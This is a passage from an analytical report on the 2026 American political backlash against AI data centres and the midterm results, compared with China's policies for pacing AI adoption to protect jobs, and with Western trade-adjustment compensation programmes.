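| Would you favour or oppose an AI data centre in your area? | Gallup, March (Jones) | 71% oppose (48% strongly), 27% favour |

The figure on human survival combines people who are mildly worried with people who are very worried, so it is weak evidence of how many would change their vote. The answers on pace are stronger evidence because respondents could choose the opposite answer and almost nobody did. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

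Opinion on data centres moved much further in a single year. The news outlet Heatmap asked registered voters four times about having a data centre near their home. In August 2025, 43% were in favour and 42% against. By February 2026, 51% were opposed, and by August 2026 three quarters were, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). More than six in ten were strongly opposed. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that no other issue had developed so fast in the poll's 15 years.

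Polls differ on the level of opposition to data centers. In the same month as Heatmap's 75%, University of Massachusetts researchers found 65% in a sample of all adults. But repeated surveys show opposition rising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that local opposition rose 12 points within months, to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed stable. Americans had been uneasy about AI since 2023, and in 2026 they directed that unease at data centers, which local councils could refuse.

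Few opponents of data centres live near one. Only 8% of Americans know there is a data centre near their home, and another 15% think there might be, according to Fortune (2026). When the Massachusetts researchers asked opponents for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, told the university's Salata Institute that people do worry about power bills but are mainly judging what it would be like to live next to a data centre.

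Part of the objection is still to AI itself. ITIF (2026), the think tank that favours rapid innovation, surveyed 2,007 adults in August. Most supported building data centres for online banking or video streaming, but support fell when the purpose was to train AI models. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" places where nobody works. When moderators explained that the buildings also run GPS and Netflix, some participants said those already worked fine. Brookings describes data centres as a convenient proxy for larger debates about inequality, billionaires and the future.

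### What voters decided in November 2026

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from the Republicans, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Several of those states are major sites of data-centre construction.

Voters decided directly on 41 local measures, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Accounts that say 40 restrictions passed are therefore not quite right. The opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other large developments.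 Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two defeats for the opponents, but it appeared the day after the vote.

The result is lopsided, but the places that voted were not a random sample. Measures tend to reach the ballot where somebody has proposed a project and neighbours have organised against it. The results are evidence that organised opponents usually win when a community votes, but not of how a typical county would decide. At least one of the 41 measures, in Emporia, Kansas, concerned battery storage. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, sees little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

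Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on them by more than three to one. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million when it began in August 2025 and supported candidates of both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that such groups struggled to turn their money into victories. In South Carolina, the Republican senator received $4.5 million from the AI industry, her opponent used this against her, and she lost.

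### Did AI help the Democrats win?

Both sides can cite polls because the pollsters asked different questions. Buchanan's firm asked voters what drove their vote, and AI came last, at 1%. An NBC News poll in October asked for the most important issue facing the country, and 3% named AI data centres. Yet in exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their decision, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

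Voters can name only one top issue but can call many things major factors, so these answers are compatible. None of them shows whether the issue changed anyone's vote, since a longtime Democratic voter who dislikes a local data centre can truthfully call it a major factor. In the same exit polls, most people who opposed a local data centre voted Democratic, but most Republicans also opposed one and voted Republican anyway.

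The Democrats had many other advantages. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026) reports that three quarters described the economy as not good or poor, and PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most seemed exhausted by President Trump. Garofalo, who thinks data centres mattered, also lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026). All of these were reasons to expect a Democratic victory, though not one this large. Voters in exit polls preferred the Democrats on almost every issue, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026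 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026), so the party's advantage on AI was not unusual.

Data centres may have influenced votes through concern about the cost of living. Many voters blame them for higher electricity prices, and Democratic candidates often linked the two complaints. A voter angry about a power bill would then appear in the polls as an economic voter. This is plausible, and it makes the small percentages for AI less conclusive, but it also makes the claim that data centres influenced votes hard to disprove.

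The most striking evidence for an AI effect is that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats by the morning after the midterms were AI boosters. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) had scored every member of Congress on AI from 1, a sceptic, to 5, a booster. But nearly all the incumbents who lose in a Democratic year are Republicans, and Republicans support data centres more than Democrats do, with average scores on that subject of 3.64 and 1.97.

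Interpreting the count requires knowing the share of boosters among all House Republicans, which the article does not give. If that share was 80%, 15 Republicans chosen at random would include 13 or more boosters about 40% of the time, so the count would be unremarkable. If the share was 60%, that would happen only about 3% of the time. Even then, a fair comparison would need Republicans in equally competitive seats, because members in safe districts can win re-election whatever their view of AI.

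The evidence from advertising points the other way. Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Christian Britschgi suggests in Reason that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats could not stand out by opposing them. Events in several states fit this explanation. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley at first opposed a moratorium, then backed one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Alternatively, campaigns in trouble may have turned to data centres because the issue was popular, in which case the advertisements were a symptom of weakness.

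Individual races are only weak evidence that opposition to data centres won elections. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, says that his pledge to fight data centres was critical because ranchers feared for their water. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's second congressional district. A year earlier, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) described early signs of the same effect in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. But winning candidates have reasons to credit their own message, and surprising wins were common in the 2026 elections.

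The headline of Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) is stronger than the article's claim. The Massachusetts researchers who wrote it, including the political scientists Jesse Rhodes and Tatishe Nteta, say that Republican ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses. Their August survey found that 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed local data centres. The issue divided Republicans, which gave Democrats an opportunity, but the survey doesn't show that enough people switched their votes to change the outcome.

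A better test would copy the method used in research on the China shock. Researchers could compare precincts near proposed data centres with similar precincts elsewhere, before and after developers announced the projects, and see whether votes shifted more where people had more at stake. The early analyses do not include this comparison. Until then, AI probably added a little to a victory with larger causes, and perhaps decided a few close local races.

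The backlash may affect policy more than it affects who holds office. Of the 34 winners of governors' races that the Associated Press had called, 32 support stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres and 12 support bans or moratoria, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. That count would include any Republicans who had kept their seats by moving towards the opponents of data centres. A position that both parties have adopted is harder to reverse than a change in who holds office, which the next election can undo.

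### Laws that stop or delay construction

Towns and counties, which control land use, hold most of the power to stop a data centre. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) that local governments are almost the only bodies able to turn a project down, and that they judge it much as they would a Walmart. The American Prospect (2025) describes two early refusals. The city council of Chandler, near Phoenix, voted unanimously against a data centre although former senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for it. In Leesburg, Indiana, the town council refused to rezone 554 acres of farmland.

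States joined in during 2026. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres, an abrupt reversal for Texas, which had courted them. By August some governors had suspended the sales tax exemptions that had attracted developers, according to PBS News. Other states were trying to make data centres pay for their own electricity, limit their water use and disclose more about their operations.

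Many of these rules are milder than the campaign language. The editors of the Washington Post, quoted in The Week's *Data centers* (2026), argue that voters are "demanding better terms" rather than rejecting data centres. Several ballot measures called for financial guarantees from developers or imposed temporary halts, such as a 180-day moratorium in Maine. But Ohio voters approved outright bans, so the Post's description does not fit everywhere. Crowley, who will govern Wisconsin with a Democratic legislature, is considering rules on disclosure, community consent and protection for people's electricity bills, as well as the moratorium he promised.

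The industry has begun to ask for rules it favours. Two days after the election, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds and called for clear rules from every level of government. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, expects the election's winners to try to keep their promises, and warns that towns will lose tax revenue. His warning has some merit, because a county that refuses a data centre gives up a large taxpayer whose few workers need little in public services. But the county shares in the benefit AI brings to the country whether or not it accepts the data centre.

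The federal government has done less. Before the election, congressional Republicans proposed a Ratepayer Protection Act to stop households paying for grid upgrades that data centres need, but it failed. Trump calls data centres critical to beating China and can veto most restrictions that a Democratic Congress passes.

The Trump administration has instead tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. The order cannot cancel state laws by itself, and the override it proposed would leave most state rules on data-centre infrastructure in place. Companies could therefore be freed from state rules on AI models and still be refused permits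 to build data centres.

### The government's own restrictions

The strongest federal interventions of 2026 came from security officials, and voters had little influence on them. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

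McGuire expected restrictions like these to follow public pressure after a crisis, but here officials acted first. A 19-day withdrawal is short compared with an American lead of several months. The uncertainty could matter more, since companies will find it harder to plan if they cannot predict which models they may sell. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

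### Threats and violence

Some people have turned to violence. In April 2026 somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note against data centres. Days later San Francisco police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Neither attack injured anyone.

These are serious crimes that could frighten local officials away from unpopular decisions, but they are the acts of individuals. Opponents have held rallies in dozens of states and packed council meetings for hours, and they mostly win by voting. The Swing rioters had no such outlet, and today's opponents would lose much of it if courts or Washington began to overrule local votes.

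### Has the race slowed?

Opponents have stopped some data centers from being built. Developers lost or abandoned at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to The Week's *The data center backlash* (2026). That is a large sum even compared with the $650 billion that four American technology giants plan to spend in the year, but it overstates how much computing power the country has lost. A project's value covers several years of spending, some developers propose more sites than they mean to build, and a company refused in one county can apply in the next.

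Opposition also raises the cost of financing. Blue Owl Capital, a lender, pulled out of a $10 billion data centre for Oracle in Michigan in 2025. The American Prospect cites this as an example of the risk of rejection affecting finance, but also mentions the lender's changing view of AI spending. Investors had the same mixture of worries after the midterms. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell to more than a tenth below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, listed doubts about financing and returns on AI spending, as well as the fear that Democrats would slow construction.

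There is no sign yet that political opposition has slowed the growth of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, but it slowed well before Americans turned against data centres, since opinion was still evenly split in August 2025. The growth figures are worldwide, though most of the new compute has gone to the United States. Capacity to run AI agents grew even faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips do more.

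Physical limits would hold back data centre construction even without protests. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 cites delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. In Texas and Northern Virginia, planned projects far exceed what the grid can support, so developers will never build some of them.

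Counts of blocked projects don't show how much compute a country has lost to local opposition, because some of those projects may have had no grid connection anyway. Suppose developers plan sites for 100 units of compute in a year, the grid can connect only 80, and local votes block 10. If the blocked sites were among the 20 without a connection, the votes don't reduce what gets built. If all 10 had a connection, and no other site can take it over in time, the country loses 10 units, an eighth of what it could have built. To measure the loss, a researcher would need to know which blocked projects had secured power.

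If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a nationwide halt to that growth lasting 180 days, the length of the Maine moratorium, would leave the United States with about 64% of the compute it would otherwise have had. This assumes that builders could not make up the lost time and that companies did not send the chips abroad. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, doubts that the local votes amount to a mandate for a national ban, since some places still want the investment.

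The backlash may also have an effect that is too recent to appear in the 2026 figures. A data centre takes a year or more to build, so most of those that opened in 2026 had their permits before opinion turned. Any loss of capacity from permits refused in 2026 would come in 2027 and 2028. Declaring the backlash harmless now could therefore be premature, as it would have been for an official judging the exposed factory towns in 2008.

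### The anger came before the layoffs

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that work related to data centres has put construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

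The count of layoffs attributed to AI includes some that had other causes, because, as Leicht warned, firms blame AI for them. It also leaves out the loss that young people fear most, which occurs when firms use AI to avoid hiring graduates. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo that they might go into debt to learn a trade and then find no work in it. Persily hears the same from students at Stanford, including skilled programmers.

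Even so, measured job losses from AI are far below the 1.5 to 2 million of the China shock, when voting shifted years after the jobs were lost. With AI, organised opposition and restrictive laws have come before any losses on that scale, which is closer to the early reaction against NAFTA.

The order of events leaves two explanations. People may be reacting in advance to losses they expect, as the polls on jobs suggest, or they may be reacting to other things, such as water, noise, power bills and rich companies that did not consult them. Mamo heard mostly the second kind of complaint. The voters he met felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, much as Mazarr describes, and were not angry about any single effect of AI.

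If local costs drive the opposition, better terms for host communities could calm it, and a weaker market for data centres might end it. If fear for jobs drives it, guarantees about water will not help for long. In that case, any large layoffs would come when opponents of AI already have local organisations, sympathetic governors and a record of winning.

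## Does China face the same trade-off?

Nobody in China can vote the national government out over AI, and no county can hold a referendum on a data centre. China's leaders still worry about a backlash, because a government without elections can face disorder or have to reverse a policy abruptly. In late November 2022, people in several cities protested against the zero-Covid lockdowns, and within about two weeks officials dropped most of the controls. The protests were only part of the reason, since the virus was already spreading despite the lockdowns and the economy was suffering.

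### The layoffs of 1998 to 2002

The leaders' concern about jobs has a precedent. Until the 1990s, a job in a Chinese state firm usually came with housing, health care and a pension. By the mid-1990s many of these firms were losing money, and from 1998 Premier Zhu Rongji forced them to close, merge or cut staff. State firms laid off 28 million people between 1998 and 2003, according to a 2004 government white paper. That is more than ten times the number of American factory job losses usually attributed to the China shock, though China's workforce was about five times as large.

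The economists John Giles, Albert Park and Cai Fang estimated in 2006 that urban unemployment rose from 6.1% in January 1996 to 11.1% in September 2002. The official rate in 2002 was lower, at about 4%, because it counted only people who had registered as unemployed.

Many laid-off workers protested. In the spring of 2002 tens of thousands of oil workers in Daqing and metalworkers in Liaoyang, both in the industrial north-east, marched over severance pay, unpaid wages and corrupt managers. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who interviewed such workers for *Against the Law* (2007), found that most organised within their own factory and appealed to promises the Communist Party had made. Police counted 74,000 "mass incidents" nationwide in 2004, up from about 10,000 in 1994, though many of these were about seized farmland rather than jobs.

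The government responded with money and force. Laid-off workers could draw a living allowance for up to three years through special re-employment centres, and the number of city residents on a minimum-income benefit rose from 4 million in 2000 to over 20 million in 2002. Courts sentenced two leaders of the Liaoyang protests, Yao Fuxin and Xiao Yunliang, to seven and four years in prison.

The Party survived a much larger loss of jobs than AI has caused anywhere so far, but it was helped by an export boom and rapid growth, which it may not have again. The boom created millions of jobs in Chinese factory towns while hurting American ones, and China's economy was soon growing more than 10% a year, about twice the recent rate. Even so, many laid-off workers over 40 never found comparable work.

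### From promoting AI to pacing it

China's main AI policy, the AI Plus programme, promotes the use of AI in almost every part of the economy and society. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the programme in August in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

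At first officials spoke mainly about the jobs AI would create. Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* describes how the plans unveiled at parliament's annual session in March 2026 relied on AI to offset an ageing workforce and slower growth. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, concluded that officials gave AI adoption priority over dealing with job losses in advance.

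The emphasis had begun to shift by June. The State Council's employment-first plan for 2026–2030 (2026) ties employment to the country's lasting stability and treats avoiding mass unemployment as a minimum requirement. Officials must be cautious about policies that would clearly reduce employment, and must assess how major projects will affect jobs. The plan also calls for an early-warning system for job losses from AI and lets local governments set up reserve funds for employment emergencies. *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that aims to develop new AI-related jobs* (Huang, 2026) notes that the plan prioritises stabilising work in labour-intensive industries. *China's five-year plan targets AI's impact on jobs* (Stan, 2026) calls tracking AI's effects a political hedge on China's own AI build-out.

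The State Council's General Office went further in October with guidelines on AI and employment. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) summarises the main idea: put AI first into jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in labour-intensive industries. The full Chinese text, published by Yicai (2026), adds some machinery:

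- Where an AI project needs market-access approval and could cause large job losses, officials must assess the risk to employment as part of the review.
- The government encourages firms to try a "buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work.
- Job losses from AI come under the same emergency planning as other mass unemployment.

This is the clearest official commitment to pacing in either of the two leading AI countries. But much of its language is soft, because the government only encourages the buffer period, sets no limit on layoffs and names no penalties. It also keeps the 70% target, so local officials have a specific number to reach but only a general instruction to be careful about jobs.

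Some local governments have started to act. Huairou, a district of Beijing, published a draft policy in July that would require an assessment of unemployment risk alongside every major project. Meanwhile, AI adoption has continued. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) were using AI by the end of 2025.

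Cai Fang, who helped measure unemployment after the state-firm layoffs, has pressed for this change. Cai (2025) wrote that new jobs may be fewer than the lost ones and arrive later, so the state should steer developers away from replacing workers. At a forum, Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, blamed the "Engels' pause" of the industrial revolution on the relations of production built around the technology rather than on the technology itself. On that view, a socialist state should be able to avoid such a pause, which gives the Party its own reason to prevent one.

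### What the courts protect

Chinese courts have given workers stronger protection than the guidelines do. Caixin Global (2026) describes a Hangzhou worker, Zhou, who checked the quality of sentences written by AI. When AI took over much of the work, the company offered Zhou another post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. Zhou refused, lost the job and then won compensation.

Chinese law lets a firm dismiss a worker, with notice and severance pay, when a major change in circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out. The company argued in effect that AI was such a change. Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court disagreed because the firm was not shrinking or in difficulty. In a similar case in Beijing, the judges treated adopting AI as the employer's deliberate choice, not an unforeseeable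 event.

The Hangzhou court released its decision just before May Day as a "typical example" of protecting both AI firms and workers (Hangzhou government, *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, 2026). Typical examples guide other judges but do not bind them. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the growing number of disputes has led to calls for clearer law, and that the State Council is working on comprehensive legislation.

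The rulings make it more expensive to replace workers with AI but do not stop it. Severance for a lawful dismissal is normally one month's pay for each year of service, and compensation for an unlawful one is twice that. For a worker who earns 25,000 yuan a month and has six years of service, a lawful dismissal costs the firm 150,000 yuan and an unlawful one 300,000. If AI does the same work for 5,000 yuan a month, the firm saves 20,000 a month and recovers the extra 150,000 yuan in seven and a half months. A worker can ask for the job back instead of compensation, but a court may find that the job no longer exists.

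Many of the people AI harms will have no legal case. *Artificial Intelligence Application and Enterprise Employment*, a 2024 study of Chinese listed companies, found that firms adopting AI took on more staff, mainly because they became more productive and expanded. But employment fell at companies in the same industry that had not adopted it. Workers at those companies lose their jobs because their employer is shrinking, which is a lawful reason for dismissal. The rulings also do not protect graduates who are never hired or freelancers without an employment contract. IANS's *AI Job Losses in China* (2026) quotes a cinematographer who worked for six years to reach that position and then lost it to software.

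### Were driverless taxis held back to protect drivers?

Shapiro's main evidence that China controls the pace of technology adoption is its handling of driverless taxis. He wrote in The Ideas Letter that the authorities had postponed widespread use of the taxis partly because of the effect on millions of taxi and ride-hailing drivers, even though many cities were technically ready.

There are good reasons to believe him. Taxi drivers are among the easiest Chinese workers to mobilise, because they meet at ranks and can bring a city's traffic to a halt by parking. After drivers in Chongqing went on strike in 2008, Bo Xilai, the city's Party chief, negotiated with them on live television. Drivers in many cities went on strike in 2015 over competition from ride-hailing apps. The government legalised ride-hailing the following year, and some cities protected local drivers by restricting who could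 drive for the apps.

The events of 2026 give his claim much less support. On the evening of 31 March, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped at once in Wuhan, leaving some passengers stuck in traffic for up to 90 minutes, according to police statements reported in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). The authorities then suspended new permits across the country for several months. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) attributes the freeze to this failure. Wuhan taxi drivers had already lost work to the cars and got some relief when the service was withdrawn, but only as a side effect of a safety measure.

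China resumed issuing robotaxi permits in July, and the company Momenta received a licence to test in Shenzhen (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). On 26 October, three days after the government published its guidelines on AI and jobs, the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had permission to run driverless taxis throughout Guangzhou, one of China's largest cities (Monika, 2026, *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*). The cars may carry paying passengers, and the industry regards such a licence as the last major test before full commercial service (China Economic Review, 2026, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*). In November a reporter for the Thai outlet Spring News (2026) rode through Shanghai in a driverless Apollo Go car.

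Officials may still have wanted to protect drivers, since a safety problem is easier to announce than a fear of strikes. They could also limit the number of cars without publishing the limit. But if protecting drivers had been their main aim, they probably would not have opened all of Guangzhou to the cars seven months after the Wuhan failure. The documented delay is better evidence that China's government will stop a technology that embarrasses it in public.

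### Will an ageing workforce make automation easier?

Shapiro's second argument for China's advantage is that its workforce is shrinking, so AI can fill vacancies instead of taking jobs, especially in factories, logistics, elder care and public administration. If a robot replaces a retiring welder, nobody is dismissed, so nobody has a grievance. The number of Chinese people aged 16 to 59 fell by almost 7 million in 2024. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found that countries with faster-ageing workforces adopt more industrial robots.

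This argument is stronger for robots than for language models. The people now retiring include many factory and construction workers, while more than 12 million people graduated from Chinese universities in 2025, most of them hoping for office work. A shortage of welders does not help an accounting graduate if AI has taken over the junior accounting jobs. China also began gradually raising its retirement age in 2025, which will keep some older people in jobs that younger ones might have filled.

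Young people in China already struggle to find work. Official unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds reached 21.3% in June 2023. The government then stopped publishing the figure for several months, and excluded students when it resumed. The new measure was 18.9% in August 2025. Youth unemployment was high before firms used AI widely, so AI can't be blamed for these rates. But AI is entering a labour market where recent graduates, the group Leicht considers most explosive, already struggle to find jobs.

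Households also have little to fall back on. IANS puts the number of people in flexible work, such as delivery and casual labour, at 320 million, or 44% of the workforce, up from 160 million in 2019. Many have weak pensions and no unemployment insurance. Insured workers receive benefits close to the local minimum wage for at most two years, so someone who had earned Zhou's 25,000 yuan would get about a tenth of that. Families therefore save heavily, which is one reason household consumption is only about 40% of China's economic output. The October guidelines promise better insurance for flexible workers, which may matter more to domestic stability than anything in them about AI.

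### Do Chinese people welcome AI?

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous. China has long been near the optimistic end. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The communications firm Edelman reported in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

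The size of this gap is doubtful because Ipsos surveys people online and warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole.

Some people may also hide their views. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested this in a 2024 article in *The China Quarterly*. When they asked Chinese people directly, more than 90% expressed support for the Communist Party. The share fell to between 50% and 70% in list experiments, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones.

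AI is a less dangerous subject than the Party, although spreading AI is official policy. Even if people exaggerated their enthusiasm for AI by 20 to 40 points, as they do their support for the Party, China's 83% would fall to between 43% and 63%, still above the American figure. People in Indonesia and Thailand, who can answer more freely, were nearly as positive in the same survey, at 80% and 77%. Fear of the authorities therefore can't account for most of the difference.

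*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) offers a historical explanation for Chinese confidence in technology. China's economy grew about a hundredfold in four decades, and most citizens experienced technical progress as better housing, transport, health care and work. American furniture workers had a different experience over the same years. But confidence that rests on rising living standards could weaken if they stop rising. People can also like AI products and still fear for their jobs. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) reports that workers were still anxious in August despite the rulings.

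### Strength, or discontent out of sight?

Shapiro thinks China's experience shows that pacing technology is "a source of power, not a drag on it". A government that can decide where AI goes first, and doesn't have to win a vote in every county, can avoid the sudden local refusals that American developers now face. But he considers the arrangement brittle because it depends on control rather than consent.

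According to Bequelin, the Chinese authorities restrict the press, universities and online speech, and consistently forbid independent organising. Workers therefore can't build the lasting unions and campaigns that turned earlier unrest in Britain into reform. This removes the third step of the backlash argument, in which the losers organise, but the losses still occur.

The best evidence about what happens next comes from the fall in China's export growth between 2013 and 2015. Filipe Campante, Davin Chor and Bingjing Li studied it with much the same method that Autor and colleagues used for the China shock, comparing prefectures (city-sized administrative regions) by how far the slowdown hit the goods each one exported. Prefectures with a worse slowdown had significantly more strikes. Their governments then emphasised stability more in their official reports and spent more on public security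 and social programmes. Beijing was also more likely to replace a Party secretary when the prefecture had more strikes than its economic trouble would predict.

This study contains evidence for both readings. Economic losses lead to unrest in China even without elections and despite the ban on independent unions, so the trade-off does not disappear. But the state detected the unrest, responded to it, and punished officials who failed to contain it. The strikes stayed local and did not slow national policy. Most were about unpaid wages or factory closures, where workers share an employer and a demand, unlike graduates who fail to find a first job.

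Robots have hurt Chinese workers, but there is no comparable record of protest. In a 2022 working paper, Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang followed Chinese households in areas with different exposure to industrial robots. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered employment by about 7.5% and hourly earnings by about 9%. People who kept their jobs worked longer hours, older workers retired earlier, and families borrowed more to keep up their spending. The study did not measure unrest. Borrowing and early retirement let people absorb a loss privately, which can hide the damage for years. The effect of Chinese imports on American elections also appeared late.

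It has also become harder to track strikes in China. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that mapped strikes from social media and news reports, recorded 1,794 in 2023 and 1,509 in 2024, then closed in June 2025. Its counts were always incomplete because censors delete posts about strikes, so a fall could mean fewer strikes or better censorship. China's leaders have police reports and internal surveys that outsiders don't, but local officials can lose their positions over strikes, so they have reason to underreport them.

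## Can sharing the gains or slowing down keep the peace, and what does it cost?

China's October guidelines promise help for people who lose work to AI, and slower adoption in industries that employ many of them. Western governments have made similar promises about trade for decades, and have compensated people who lost out and protected industries from competition. In 2026 several American AI companies also asked for limits on how fast the technology itself advances. These remedies address different grievances, and some would weaken a country's technological lead far more than others.

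### Compensation for trade

When Western governments reopened their economies after 1945, they kept the means to protect their citizens. The political scientist John Ruggie, borrowing from Polanyi, called this arrangement embedded liberalism in *International Regimes, Transactions, and Change* (1982). Under the gold standard, a country that imported more than it exported had to let wages and jobs fall until its trade balance recovered. The Bretton Woods agreement of 1944 let governments control the flow of money across borders and adjust their exchange rates, so they could cut tariffs and still aim for full employment.

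The economist Dani Rodrik found some evidence of this bargain in *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998). Countries that traded more in the early 1960s expanded their public spending more over the next three decades. Rodrik argued that trade exposes people to foreign shocks they cannot control, and that public spending insures them. The same year, Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg argued instead that small countries trade more and also need more government for their size, because fewer taxpayers share the fixed costs of running a state. Under either explanation, heavy public spending did not stop small open countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands from becoming rich.

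The United States made its own version of the bargain in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted Congress to approve large tariff cuts. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lost their jobs to imports, and later to offshoring. The workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated the cause of the job losses.

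The programme stayed small. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that in places exposed to Chinese imports, federal disability payments rose more than thirty times as much as payments under the programme. Disability benefits mostly support people who have left work, so they do little to help anyone find a new job. In July 2022 Congress let the programme's authority lapse, and the department stopped accepting new workers into it.

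People who did get help seem to have benefited for a while. The department assigned petitions more or less at random to investigators, some of whom approved many more than others. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) used this variation to compare similar workers. Those who won approval earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years than those who did not, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica, however, found that participants still earned less than comparable unemployed people in the fourth year. Hyman's method is more convincing because people who choose long retraining may have had worse prospects to begin with.

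The programme's wage insurance did especially well. It paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, for up to two years and up to $10,000. Someone who went from a $45,000 job to a $35,000 job received $5,000 a year. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and under reasonable assumptions the insurance paid for itself.

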